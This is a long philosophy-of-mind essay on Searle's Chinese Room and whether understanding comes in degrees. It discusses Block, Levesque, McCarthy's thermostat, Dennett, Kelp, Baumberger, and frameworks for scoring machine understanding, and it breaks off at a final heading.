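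Searle was right that neither speed nor size turns form into meaning. If doing a billion meaningless steps gives no understanding, it is hard to see why doing them in a second would help. But defenders of strong AI can challenge the intuition without claiming that speed or size creates understanding, by pointing out that nobody has ever watched a process this fast and large, or could follow one in imagination. Readers who feel sure that nothing in the room understands are picturing a man who consults a book and writes an answer within minutes, and no such man could be running the program.

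### Looking an answer up and working it out

Searle's story is vague about the rules. In his 1990 version, a rule might tell the man to take a certain squiggle from one basket and put it next to a certain squoggle from another. Some readers will picture a giant phrase book with every question printed beside its answer. This would be a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs, and most people would agree that something can use one without understanding anything.

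The best-known use of such a lookup table is in Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagined that programmers had listed every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second message, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it would have no intelligence, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

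Block concluded that two systems can behave identically, and would still do so if questioned differently, even though only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. He claimed only that some kinds of processing are not intelligent, not that just one kind can be. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

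Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge has even 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10<sup>90</sup> ways for 30 turns to go, and the table needs a reply for each. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which is only about what intelligence is, but it does affect how we picture Searle's room, because any rule book that could exist would have to be far more compact than a table. Following its rules would involve breaking questions down, keeping track of what people had said and working out replies to questions that its writers had never thought of.

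In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque made this point with a simpler example, the Summation Room. People outside send in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the man inside sends back the totals. A table of all the answers is again impossible, because each number can take about 10<sup>10</sup> values, which makes about 10<sup>200</sup> different lists. Any book of instructions that fits in the universe must therefore contain a method of adding. The usual school method takes very little space, since it needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. The man can use it to add the numbers to a running total one by one.

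Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and still understands nothing. Levesque used his Summation Room to challenge this answer. Someone who memorised the room's book and could then add any such list of numbers in his head would have learned to add. So Searle can't assume that a man who memorises rules for shuffling symbols always lacks the ability that people outside the room attribute to him. Levesque concluded that even this simple behaviour "cannot be produced without appropriate mental qualities".

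However, following the method is not all we might mean by understanding sums. Suppose the book replaces the ten digits with unfamiliar squiggles. The man learns which squiggle to write under which pair and when to carry a mark to the next column, and all his totals are correct. He can add, just as the person working Turing's paper machine can play chess, but he may not know that the squiggles stand for quantities. If someone gave him three apples and then four more, it might not occur to him that the method applied to them. He also wouldn't need to know why carrying works. In time he might notice that adding one particular squiggle leaves every other unchanged and guess that it means zero, but he could guess this only because he already knew about numbers.

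Searle could therefore accept the Summation Room and say that the man has acquired a skill without the meanings. He could add that school addition is short enough for a person to grasp as a whole, which nobody could do with 20,000 volumes for Chinese. Even so, the example weakens the intuition about his own room. Although it is easy to be certain that a phrase book understands nothing, we should be less certain about a system that works out its answers, because it must have at least some of the abilities that go with understanding. An argument that such a system understands nothing has to be about procedures and can't rest on our reaction to a lookup table.

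### Does it matter who wrote the rules?

Even people who picture a procedure may imagine one that programmers wrote by hand, as Schank's group did. The writer Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models work so differently that they fatally undermine Searle's argument. He illustrates this with a map that places animals by how deadly and how fast they are. A rattlesnake might be at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). The vectors in a language model work similarly but have thousands of dimensions. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Wright stresses that the model comes to represent the meanings of words although nobody tells it what they mean.

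Wright contrasts this with Searle's manuals, which he says convert one string of symbols into another with no map of meaning in between. He infers that language models have semantics as well as syntax. For those who also require a link between words and things, he points to models that can identify an apple in a camera image and suggest a dessert to make with it.

But Searle never said that the manuals lack such a map. He let the programmers write any program they liked, and his thesis, as early as 1980, was about running a computer program, with no restriction to hand-written ones. If the 20,000 volumes held a trained network's numbers, the man could multiply and add the coordinates for "tiger" without knowing that they had anything to do with an animal. When the Churchlands argued that neural networks escape the Chinese Room because they don't follow rules for symbols, Searle replied that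 his argument "applies to any computational system". Wright's argument shows that a program can contain far more than pairs of squiggles, but it doesn't show that such a map gives the system meanings of its own.

Wright also prefers a definition of understanding that leaves out the experience of understanding. On his account, a system understands if it uses information-processing structures comparable to those critical to understanding in a human brain. By this definition, he thinks language models have some elements of understanding but not all. Someone who uses the word as Searle did can accept the comparison with brains and still deny that the models understand.

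In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Chang-Eop Kim makes the more cautious claim that the Chinese Room is an "implementation-dependent" thought experiment, meaning that its power to persuade depends on a particular picture of how the system works. By contrast, the trolley problem poses the same moral conflict between saving five people and saving one whether the vehicle is a trolley or a self-driving car. Kim draws on two philosophers who disagree about thought experiments. John Norton regards them as arguments in disguise, so changing a premise undermines the conclusion. Tamar Gendler thinks that imagining a scene can also produce intuitions directly. Kim suggests that this is why the Chinese Room still persuades people long after AI stopped working the way the story suggests.

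Kim identifies two assumptions behind the image. The first is that a designer writes the rules in advance and the symbols have only the relations those rules state. The second is that the system has no access to what kind of processing it is doing. He argues that modern networks depart from both. For example, he cites work by Nanda and colleagues in which a small network trained on a kind of addition developed a method nobody had programmed. Kim says explicitly that none of this shows Searle's conclusion to be false. It does show that people who apply that conclusion to learned networks need an argument that doesn't rely on the old image.

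This is a fair demand, but Kim overstates the contrast. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it answers questions, much like the text of a printed book. Schank's scripts already related eating to ordering and paying. A rule book that has to work answers out must also capture a good deal about how things in the world are related. Kim's description of the rule book as reflecting nothing of the world therefore fits a look-up table better than a program that converses perfectly. Searle's claim about the man applies to learned rules as well as hand-written ones.

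Kim also confuses the man with the system when he argues against the second assumption. His evidence is that language models can sometimes report correctly on their own internal states. Kim says we would be less sure that the man understood nothing if he began to report accurately that he was processing something to do with emotions. But if the man were working through a language model by hand, any such report would appear in the Chinese answers, and he would copy it out without knowing what it was about.

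## Why did Searle accept degrees of understanding and still answer zero?

In 1980, before turning to the systems reply, Searle responded to critics who questioned the word "understand" itself. They had told him that understanding comes in many degrees, kinds and levels, and that "he understands it" is often neither plainly true nor plainly false, so people have to decide what to say because no fact settles it. Searle answered "of course, of course" but said that none of this affected his argument. There are clear cases of understanding and clear cases where there is none, and he needed only those.

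Searle wrote that he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He said his car and his adding machine understood nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". He put computers running programs like Schank's in the same group, and wrote that their understanding "is zero", rather than partial or incomplete like his understanding of German.

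Searle took it to be metaphor when people say that an automatic door knows when to open, or that an adding machine knows how to add but not divide. We make tools for our own purposes, so we naturally talk as if the tools had purposes too. If supporters of strong AI had meant only that a computer understands stories the way a door understands instructions, he wouldn't have thought the question worth discussing. But the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had claimed in 1963 that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people, and he wanted to test that claim.

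Searle's list includes two kinds of zero understanding. He knew no Chinese but could have learned it, whereas a car can't learn anything. A note in his article helps explain the difference. He wrote that understanding implies both having mental states that are about something and those states being true or successful, and that he was concerned here only with having them. If he misread the German version of the hamburger story and thought the man had eaten his food, he would have a false thought about the man and the hamburger. On Searle's view, the computer has no thought about the hamburger at all, true or false. So at least some of the difference between his French and his German is in how much he gets right, while the computer gets a zero because it has no thoughts that could be right or wrong.

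### Four things "degrees" can mean

Someone who says that understanding comes in degrees may be making any of these claims:

- Of those who understand something, some understand it better than others.
- There is no sharp line between understanding nothing and understanding a little.
- Understanding has several parts, and it is possible to have one without another.
- Only more of the same lies between a thermostat and a person.

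Searle can accept that some people understand better than others, since his own languages were his example of it.

Searle can also accept that the line between no understanding and some is blurred. People disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but they agree about a man with no hair at all. Searle needs computers to fall well outside the blurred region. That is easy to believe of a car, but harder to believe of a machine that, as he stipulated, answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. And if people have to decide the borderline cases, their decisions may change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block suggested in 1980 that we might need to adjust our concept of understanding to fit a world in which certain robots belong to the same natural kind as humans.

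The claim that understanding has parts is more awkward for Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say the way people understand quantum mechanics. We can use the equations to make predictions, but we don't deeply understand why they are as they are. If being able to use something correctly is one part of understanding it, a machine might have that part and lack the rest.

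Whether this would refute Searle depends on how the parts combine. If they add up, a machine with any of them has some understanding. But they might multiply, like the length and width of a rectangle, which has no area if its width is zero. Searle treats meaning like the width, so a machine without it has no understanding, however skilled it is with symbols. His opponents can fairly ask why meaning has this role, but they can't assume that the parts add up.

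Searle would be wrong if the only difference between a thermostat and a person were more processing of a kind a program can supply, because a program that did enough of it would then understand. He considered a version of this view in 1980. Supporters of strong AI might say that when he reads English, he is doing the same thing he does with the Chinese symbols, or more of it. He couldn't disprove this, but he found it incredible. The man in the room already has as good a program for Chinese as anyone could write, so it is hard to see how more symbol handling would make him understand Chinese. This is a reasonable point about the man, but it doesn't answer the systems reply.

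### Wet and dry

A scale can have both degrees and a zero. One towel can be wetter than another, and a towel can also be completely dry. Height is different, because even the shortest person has some height. If "understands" works like "wet", a computer may understand nothing at all, and the fact that understanding has degrees doesn't refute Searle.

A property can have borderline cases and still be completely absent from some things. People may disagree about whether a towel that has hung in a steamy bathroom is wet, but not about a brick that has just come out of a kiln. Improving something also doesn't always give it more of the property. Meteorologists can make a simulated storm ten times more detailed without making the desk under the computer any wetter. Searle thinks that improving a program for Chinese likewise adds no understanding.

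So his position is consistent, though some of the critics he was answering seem to have doubted it. That doesn't settle whether the computer's understanding is in fact zero. We can test whether a towel is dry by weighing it before and after a few hours in a warm oven, but nobody has a comparable test for meaning.

### Where the zero comes from

Searle's claim about the computer's understanding, "it is zero," is the conclusion of the Chinese Room argument, which infers that the computer doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man doesn't. Searle wrote it before answering any replies, in the same paragraph as the car and the adding machine, so a reader could easily mistake it for an observation as obvious about computers as about cars. But just before it, he said that he *would argue* that the computer understands nothing.

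Someone who accepts the systems reply thinks this inference fails, because the man is only a part of what runs the program. Telling them that the machine can't understand a little Chinese because its understanding is zero just repeats the conclusion of an argument they have already rejected. Searle can say "zero" instead of "not much" because the man can report that he understands nothing, but that report is about the man himself. If it doesn't extend to the system, the system might understand everything, nothing or something in between.

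Searle's example of a car doesn't help his argument, because nobody is tempted to explain how a car works by supposing that it understands anything. But the machine in the room answers questions about new stories. Searle could call it a clear case of no understanding, but his opponents would reply that it is the case in dispute.

Herbert Simon, whose 1963 claim had provoked Searle, returned to the question in a 2002 paper with Stuart Eisenstadt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that settling whether a program understands requires a definition of "understand" that provides a test. By their definition, understanding requires using something that determines what a word applies to, and they described three actual programs that they thought did this. They thought it easier to establish understanding in a machine than in a person, since we can see exactly how the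 machine works. Searle would not have accepted their definition. He had relied on clear cases instead of giving a definition, which works only if both sides agree which cases are clear.

Searle's answer of zero also goes beyond what the Chinese Room argument supports. The argument is that no program is enough by itself for understanding, so if it succeeds, a computer gets no understanding *from its program*. To conclude that the computer has none at all, Searle must also assume that its hardware doesn't supply any. He probably thought this too obvious to mention, and for an adding machine it is. But he considered it an empirical question which materials can produce a mind, and the thought experiment can't answer that.

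### What a thermostat believes

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made a provocative case for continuity. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He described one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree colder than its setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. He gave it three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, and the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs.

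McCarthy thought it legitimate to say that a machine believes something if this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us predict the machine or repair it. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had kept a controller from shutting off the hot water. McCarthy also preferred to attribute mental qualities one by one, without first asking whether a machine has a mind, because he thought the machines of the time had "rather varied little minds".

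Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall", to have real beliefs. Beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he didn't think a thermostat could have any of these. He held that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. Searle argued that if McCarthy were right that thermostats have beliefs, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could never explain how minds differ from livers. In a later book, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed three, and Searle wrote that he admired McCarthy's courage.

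Searle acknowledged that he gave no argument for his starting point. His complaint that the mind would be everywhere isn't quite fair to McCarthy, who had written about most machines capable of solving problems, but Searle's list of machines that would have beliefs included the telephone and the light switch. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* also recommends whichever attribution explains a thing's behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so stones get none. McCarthy found it hard to attribute beliefs to cars too, although they are more complex than thermostats. His view therefore also assigns zero beliefs to some things, and he didn't think that adding complexity was enough to change that.

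McCarthy did not claim that the thermostat understands anything. He wrote that "too cold" is a phrase in our language, not the thermostat's, so there is no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept. He admitted that ascribing beliefs to something so simple had only modest benefit. Searle could agree with most of this and call the talk of beliefs a handy metaphor. They disagree about whether having a belief is anything more than being usefully described as having one. The thermostat doesn't settle that, but it shows that on McCarthy's answer even a very simple machine can have beliefs.

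### From making sense to empathy

Schank came to describe understanding as a spectrum that runs from "making sense" through "cognitive understanding" to complete empathy. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing his 1984 book with Peter Childers, *The Cognitive Computer*, reported that Schank saw his group's work as moving AI from making sense of its input towards cognitive understanding. He granted that no machine would ever reach truly human empathy.

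Schank's earlier definition seems to belong near the bottom of this spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that his program SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. In the burnt hamburger story, the chain might run from the burnt food to the man's anger to his leaving without paying. A program that can build such a chain is clearly ahead of one that can only find the subject and verb of each sentence.

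Searle can accept that one program is ahead of the other. He can still ask whether the lower end of Schank's spectrum is a low degree of understanding or something else, since a program may link "burnt" to "angry" without knowing what either word refers to. Schank later wrote in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015) that machines cannot think. His change of mind shows that someone can describe understanding as a matter of degree and still deny that computers have any, though it is not an argument against the spectrum.

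Dennett's version is more ambitious, because he tried to explain how a mind could be built from things without minds. You On AI Field Guide's *Daniel Dennett* describes him as holding that uncomprehending parts build comprehension from the ground up. He liked to say that such parts "sorta" understand. When someone reads the hamburger story, for example, one part of the mind might recognise letters, another might pick out words, and another might keep track of who "he" is. Each part sorta understands its own job, but none understands the story. Each is made of simpler parts that understand less, down to parts so simple that nobody would say they understand anything.

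So Dennett's scale also includes zero, but he denies that there must be a sudden leap somewhere on the way up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought programming was precisely what could give something a mind, although he considered it unlikely in practice that the right programs would run on anything except an organic human brain. In Dennett's terms, the man in the room is a part that does a simple job, so it is no surprise that he doesn't understand Chinese.

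The word "sorta" can make it look too easy to get understanding from parts that lack it. It suggests that each part contributes a small quantity of understanding, so that enough parts must add up to a large one. But a whole can have a property that its parts don't have to any degree, as a house is built from bricks that are not themselves small houses. This helps Dennett, because he doesn't have to show that the simplest parts sorta understand. He still has to claim that the right arrangement of parts is enough for understanding, which Searle denies when the arrangement is a program.

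### Toddlers and dogs

We credit some creatures with understanding a little language. A toddler may call every four-legged animal "doggie", and a dog may run to the door at the word "walk" but understand nothing else in the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such creatures as understanding a language "un poco" and suggests that we may apply more relaxed standards to them than to adults. It also questions whether we mean to attribute hidden conscious states to a dog when we say it understands "walk". If we judge by how the dog responds to the word, a machine could respond as well or better.

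Dogs are not a problem for Searle's view, because he was willing to credit them with mental states and can place them between himself and the car. It is also misleading to think that a dog has a small amount of what a conversational program has a lot of. Saying that each understands "a little" hides how different the dog, which knows very few words but has been on walks and wants another, is from the program, which can discuss walks at any length but has never wanted one.

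Toddlers are a better argument for continuity because we were all toddlers once. Every speaker of Chinese began as a fertilised egg that understood nothing, and nobody could name the day understanding began. Searle, like Dennett, has to accept that understanding can develop from nothing by small steps. But a child's brain changes physically throughout, so her progress isn't evidence that a program could develop understanding in the same way.

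### Small steps from a thermostat

A tempting argument against any difference in kind also relies on small steps. We could give McCarthy's thermostat a sensor that detects whether the furnace has responded, roughly the improvement he wanted for his own house. We could then add a record of past faults, a way of reporting them in words, and other equally minor features until the machine behaves just like a person. No single addition seems able to turn something that understands nothing into something that understands. So if the last machine understands, the thermostat must already have understood a little.

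However, the same reasoning works in the other direction. If the thermostat understands nothing, and no single addition makes the difference, then the last machine understands nothing either. The same kind of premise would prove that a wet towel never dries, since losing one droplet never makes a wet towel dry. Even steps can also lead to an abrupt change. Water cooled from 5°C by a tenth of a degree at a time stays liquid for dozens of steps and then normally freezes. A chain of small steps therefore can't show whether there is a difference in kind.

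Searle would say that every machine in this series is at zero, because each step changes only the program, the sensors or the motors, and he thinks none of these supplies what understanding requires. He could say this even of the last machine, however it behaves. Replacing neurons with chips is a harder case for him, because that series begins with someone who undoubtedly understands, and the material changes while the behaviour stays the same.

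Both kinds of series also raise the question of what is lost or gained along the way. For the towel it is water. For understanding, Searle's answer is the causal powers of the brain, but he couldn't say which powers those are, so he couldn't say how far along either series a machine would have to be before it understood anything. He may still be right that something is missing, just as people could tell wet from dry long before they knew any chemistry. But they could feel the towel, while Searle's only evidence about a computer was the man's word that he knew no Chinese.

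## What does it mean to understand more or less?

To say how much a machine understands, we first need to know what it would have more of if it understood more. A towel is wetter when it holds more water. Philosophers often explain understanding in terms of connections. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) quotes the common idea that to understand is "to see how things hang together". Two people may remember the same facts about the restaurant in Searle's story, but if only one of them sees that the man left without paying *because* his food was burnt, she understands the story better. She would understand it better still if she saw more connections like this, and less well if some of those she thought she saw were wrong.

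The philosopher James Woodward explained "seeing" a connection as being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who has only memorised that the hamburger was burnt and that the man didn't pay may not know whether he would have paid if it had been cooked properly.

It doesn't normally take much for us to say that someone understands something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that people readily say they understand why a coffee cup spilled. So a theory of degrees of understanding has to explain both what makes one person's understanding better than another's and how much understanding someone needs before we can simply say "she understands".

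### Starting from the top

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, thinks most theories go wrong by starting with the minimum required for understanding, which they usually set too high. Many philosophers hold, for example, that understanding something requires knowing an explanation of it. Kelp's counterexample, taken from Peter Lipton, is Galileo's argument about a heavy and a light object tied together. If heavier things fell faster, the light object would slow the heavy one. But the two together are heavier than either, so they should fall faster than either. The contradiction shows that acceleration can't depend on mass. Kelp thinks someone who follows this argument understands why acceleration is independent of mass, although the argument only rules out the alternative and doesn't explain what acceleration does depend on.

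Kelp therefore starts with the best possible understanding and measures everything else by its distance from that. He argues that even knowing everything about something isn't enough for the best possible understanding of it. In his example, a drop of some substance turns a piece of blue litmus paper red. A man knows that the drop caused the change, that acids and only acids do this, that the substance was an acid, and that the paper turned red because the substance was an acid. He heard each fact from a different person in a different language, and although he speaks all four languages, he hasn't yet put the facts together. Kelp says the man has little or no understanding of what happened, and that learning more facts in the same piecemeal way wouldn't help him much.

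So maximal understanding requires knowledge that is complete and fully connected. The man's beliefs must depend on one another in the way the facts do. For instance, his belief that the substance was an acid should rest on his beliefs that it turned the paper red and that only acids do that. The closer he comes to complete and connected knowledge, the better he understands. But Kelp doesn't say how to measure the distance. If one person knows a great many loosely connected facts and another knows a few tightly connected ones, we can't tell from his theory which of them is closer to maximal understanding.

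The connections also have to be known, not just imagined. Kelp describes someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can answer many questions about her story and correct small errors in it. But the story doesn't improve her understanding of how elephants evolved, even if it happens to be true, because she learned nothing about elephants by making it up.

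Kelp thinks the standard for applying the plain word "understands" depends on the context. Each context sets some task, and a person understands in that context if she knows enough to succeed at it, assuming she has whatever other skills it requires. This assumption allows for people such as a dyslexic student, who may know the material but be unable to show it in the expected way. He borrows an example from Daniel Wilkenfeld about the geography of Scotland. Primary school teachers discussing an exam may truly say that a pupil understands it, while a committee hiring a professor of geography would have to deny this, even though the pupil's knowledge is the same in both cases. Lowering the standard doesn't help something with no understanding at all, so Searle could accept Kelp's view and still hold that the computer has none.

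### Several ways to understand better

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, doubts that a single kind of maximal understanding applies in every context. He prefers to say directly what makes understanding better or worse. On his account, people understand a subject through a theory, which can be anything from a climate model to a history book. They must be willing to rely on the theory, but they don't have to believe it is literally true, since scientists use models they know are simplified. How well they understand the subject depends on how well they can use the theory, how well it fits the facts, and how good their reasons are for relying on it.

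Baumberger supports this with pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In one pair, two climate scientists can both run the same model on a computer. One has experimented with it so much that she can tell roughly how the results would change if part of the model were different, while the other has to run it to find out. The first understands climate change better because she has a better grasp of the model. In another pair, both scientists use the model equally well, but one can check for herself how well it fits the evidence, while the other has to take her colleagues' word for it.

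A theory's fit with the facts is different from its success in prediction. Baumberger points out that treating clouds more faithfully can make a climate model's predictions worse if the model has errors elsewhere, for example in how much moisture it puts in the air. He thinks the changed model still gives a better understanding of the climate, as long as it performs reasonably well. If he is right, a machine that gives more accurate answers than another doesn't necessarily understand more.

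Improving on one of his three dimensions can also mean doing worse on another. A very detailed model may fit the facts better but be so complicated that nobody can follow how it works. The extra detail may be worth it for projecting the climate of one region, while a simple model that students can use may be better in a classroom. Baumberger admits that he has no general rule for these trade-offs. One of his reviewers objected that his account therefore leaves a wide range of cases undecided. Baumberger answered that we can use our judgements about some cases to work out how much weight each dimension has, and then test those weights on other cases.

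According to Baumberger, someone who relies on a theory can have minimal understanding if they do at all well on just one of the three dimensions. But he doubts that we would ever say outright that such a person understands the subject. As in Kelp's account, the standard for saying so depends on the context. It can be a separate threshold for each dimension or a combined one, which would let a good grasp make up for weak evidence.

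Other philosophers, including Alison Hills, tie understanding to abilities such as drawing conclusions and giving explanations in both real and hypothetical cases. This suggests another scale, on which people understand more as they can do more. Baumberger describes how the lower part of this scale might look. Someone with a minimal grasp of a theory can follow another person's explanation and put it in her own words. Someone with a good grasp can apply the theory to new cases herself and knows where it stops working. A student who can only repeat the lecturer's sentences hasn't reached even the minimal grasp.

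Kelp doesn't think abilities are part of understanding itself. He imagines a being that knows everything but is completely passive. It can't even draw an inference, and doesn't need to, because it already knows every conclusion. He thinks this being would understand everything. The case is so strange that it's hard to be confident about it, and people who think of understanding as an ability could reject his verdict. But even on Kelp's view, the being's knowledge has to be connected, so an infinitely long list of facts wouldn't understand anything.

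### Who understands what?

All these theories are about people, and some are hard to apply to machines. If understanding is a kind of knowledge and knowledge requires belief, we first have to settle whether machines have beliefs. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a framework that doesn't commit anyone to one theory. They treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so every question about it has the form "Does S understand T?"

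The system might be large language models in general, one particular trained model, a model with access to the internet, or the combination of a model and the person prompting it. Chen and colleagues say that in this last case the understanding need not be in any one part. Supporters of the systems reply say the same about the Chinese Room. The target must also be specified, since "language" could mean the meanings of words or the grammar of English, and a system might understand one much better than the other.

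On some accounts, understanding a target depends on what is inside the system, such as a representation of how the target's parts affect one another. Chen and colleagues call these accounts model-based. On ability-based accounts, understanding depends on what the system can do. An account can combine the two, and it can add requirements about the system's history or experience.

Their example for history is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who says that the system understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, must be relying on its history, because its internal state and abilities fit both patients equally well. For experience, they cite the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells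 her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't yet had a certain experience, not that she misunderstands the word.

According to Chen and colleagues, each of these can come in degrees:

- A deeper internal model contains more basic principles. Newton's laws of motion are deeper in this sense than Kepler's laws about the planets, because we can derive Kepler's from Newton's.
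- A system with greater abilities copes with a wider range of situations, including ones unlike those it learned from.
- A better history involves more contact with the target, or more direct contact. A system trained on pictures of strawberries as well as descriptions has had more to do with strawberries than one trained on descriptions alone.
- Richer experience might also make for better understanding, if understanding requires experience at all. Someone who has tasted strawberries may understand them better than someone who has only read about them.

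### The table and the formula

Chen and colleagues show how much depends on these choices by comparing two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of the distances observed for 1 second, 2 seconds, and so on. EQUATION stores no observations and calculates the distance as d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. It gives 4.9 metres for 1 second and 19.6 metres for 2. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the falls recorded in LOOK-UP's table. On an imaginary test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

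A scientist called Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because performing well is at least part of understanding. Dr Decode says EQUATION does, because it captures how distance depends on time. For Dr Decode, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding. The two scientists agree about everything the programs do and how they do it. More testing won't settle their dispute, because they mean different things by "understanding".

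Someone who thinks understanding is an ability doesn't have to side with Dr Benchmark, however. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, which isn't in the table, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. We could also ask Woodward's kind of question and change the gravity. On the Moon, g is only about 1.6, so a stone falls about 3.2 metres in two seconds. We can get this answer from EQUATION by changing one number, but no number in LOOK-UP stands for gravity, so we would have to go to the Moon and measure the falls for a new table. We do have to change the number in EQUATION ourselves, because the program as described accepts only a time.

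LOOK-UP does better if we ask about history. If its entries are real measurements, it is directly connected to real falls, air resistance included. Chen and colleagues think this might justify saying that it understands something, as long as that something is narrow. It would be too generous to say that it understands gravity. They don't say where EQUATION's formula came from, though they take its form as evidence that measurements somehow shaped it. Asking about experience doesn't readily distinguish the two programs.

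Kelp's theory also seems to favour EQUATION. LOOK-UP is like the man who heard four facts in four languages, because nothing in the table relates the distance for 2 seconds to the distance for 1. So perhaps LOOK-UP has the better record of how far certain objects fell in certain conditions, but EQUATION comes closer to understanding falling.

### Putting numbers on it

Someone might still want a single score for each program. To get one, we have to decide how well each program captures the structure of falling, and how much that matters compared with accuracy. The structure scores here are invented for illustration, with 0.1 for LOOK-UP and 0.9 for EQUATION. If w is the share of the weight that goes to accuracy, the totals are:

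- LOOK-UP: 0.83w + 0.1(1 − w)
- EQUATION: 0.76w + 0.9(1 − w)

LOOK-UP scores 0.07 higher on accuracy and 0.8 lower on structure. If accuracy has weight w and structure has weight 1 − w, LOOK-UP's total is higher only when 0.07w is greater than 0.8(1 − w). That happens when w is more than 0.8 ÷ 0.87, or about 92%.

| Weight on accuracy | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
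| 95% | 0.79 | 0.77 |

This doesn't prove that EQUATION understands more, because different structure scores would move the threshold. With structure scores of 0.4 and 0.6, LOOK-UP would score higher once accuracy had more than about 74% of the weight. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them was also a choice.

The facts about falling objects don't determine how much weight to give accuracy and structure. An engineer who needs to know how far a part will drop in two seconds may care almost only about accuracy, while a physics teacher may care mostly about structure. They can rank the programs differently without either being wrong.

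Some rankings aren't arbitrary, though. Suppose a third program adds air resistance to the formula and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.95 for structure. It beats both of the others whatever the weights are. In general, if one system is at least as good as another in every respect that matters, and better in at least one, we can say it understands more without choosing any weights. If each is better in some respect, we have to choose weights to rank them. Searle's French may have been better than his German in every way, which would explain why nobody has questioned his ranking of them.

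### Kim's three dimensions

Kim, who argued that the Chinese Room depends on an outdated picture of computers, makes a similar point in the title of his paper, *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*. A scalar is a quantity that a single number can express, such as temperature. He proposes to replace the question of whether a system understands with a profile on three dimensions:

- The structural dimension is how well the relations among a system's internal states match the relations among things in the world. If Paris is closer to Lyon than to Tokyo, for instance, the system's representation of Paris should be closer to its representation of Lyon. At a deeper level, the system can combine relations it knows in order to deal with new arrangements.
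- The self-modelling dimension is how far a system's reports about its internal states depend on those states. One way to test it is to push a network's internal activity in the direction associated with telescopes. The network should then report a thought about telescopes more often than it does after a random push of the same size.
- The phenomenal dimension is whether there is any experience, and how much.

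Kim treats the structural and self-modelling dimensions of understanding as matters of degree. He leaves open whether machines have any phenomenal understanding. Beckmann and Queloz place having a model of the world and reasoning by combining its parts on separate axes, but Kim regards both as levels of the structural dimension.

Kim's best argument for separating the dimensions is that, in familiar cases, one can be present without another. A skilled chess player may see at a glance how the pieces on a board affect one another but be unable to explain how she reached her judgement. A honeybee's dance encodes the distance and direction of food, and nobody knows whether the bee experiences anything while dancing. Kim doesn't claim that the dimensions are fully independent, since a system with no internal structure would have nothing to report on.

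However, Kim describes a scalar as "a single quantity that is either present or absent", which confuses being a single quantity with being all or nothing. Temperature is a single quantity, and it comes in degrees. So someone could agree with him that understanding isn't all or nothing and still think one number is enough to measure it. Examples like the chess player count against that view because they show that someone can have a lot of one thing and little of another.

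Kim also uses his dimensions to reinterpret the Chinese Room. He places it high on the phenomenal dimension and near zero on the other two, and concludes that the room shows experience alone isn't enough for understanding. But he again confuses the man with the system, taking the high score from the man and at least one of the low scores from the rule book. The man knows a great deal about how restaurants work, though he can't connect any of it with the Chinese characters. Whether the whole room experiences anything is disputed. If we specify which system we are scoring, as Chen and colleagues recommend, we get at least two profiles, neither of which matches Kim's. We also have to specify the target of understanding, because the man would score very differently for English than for Chinese.

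### A logic of understanding better

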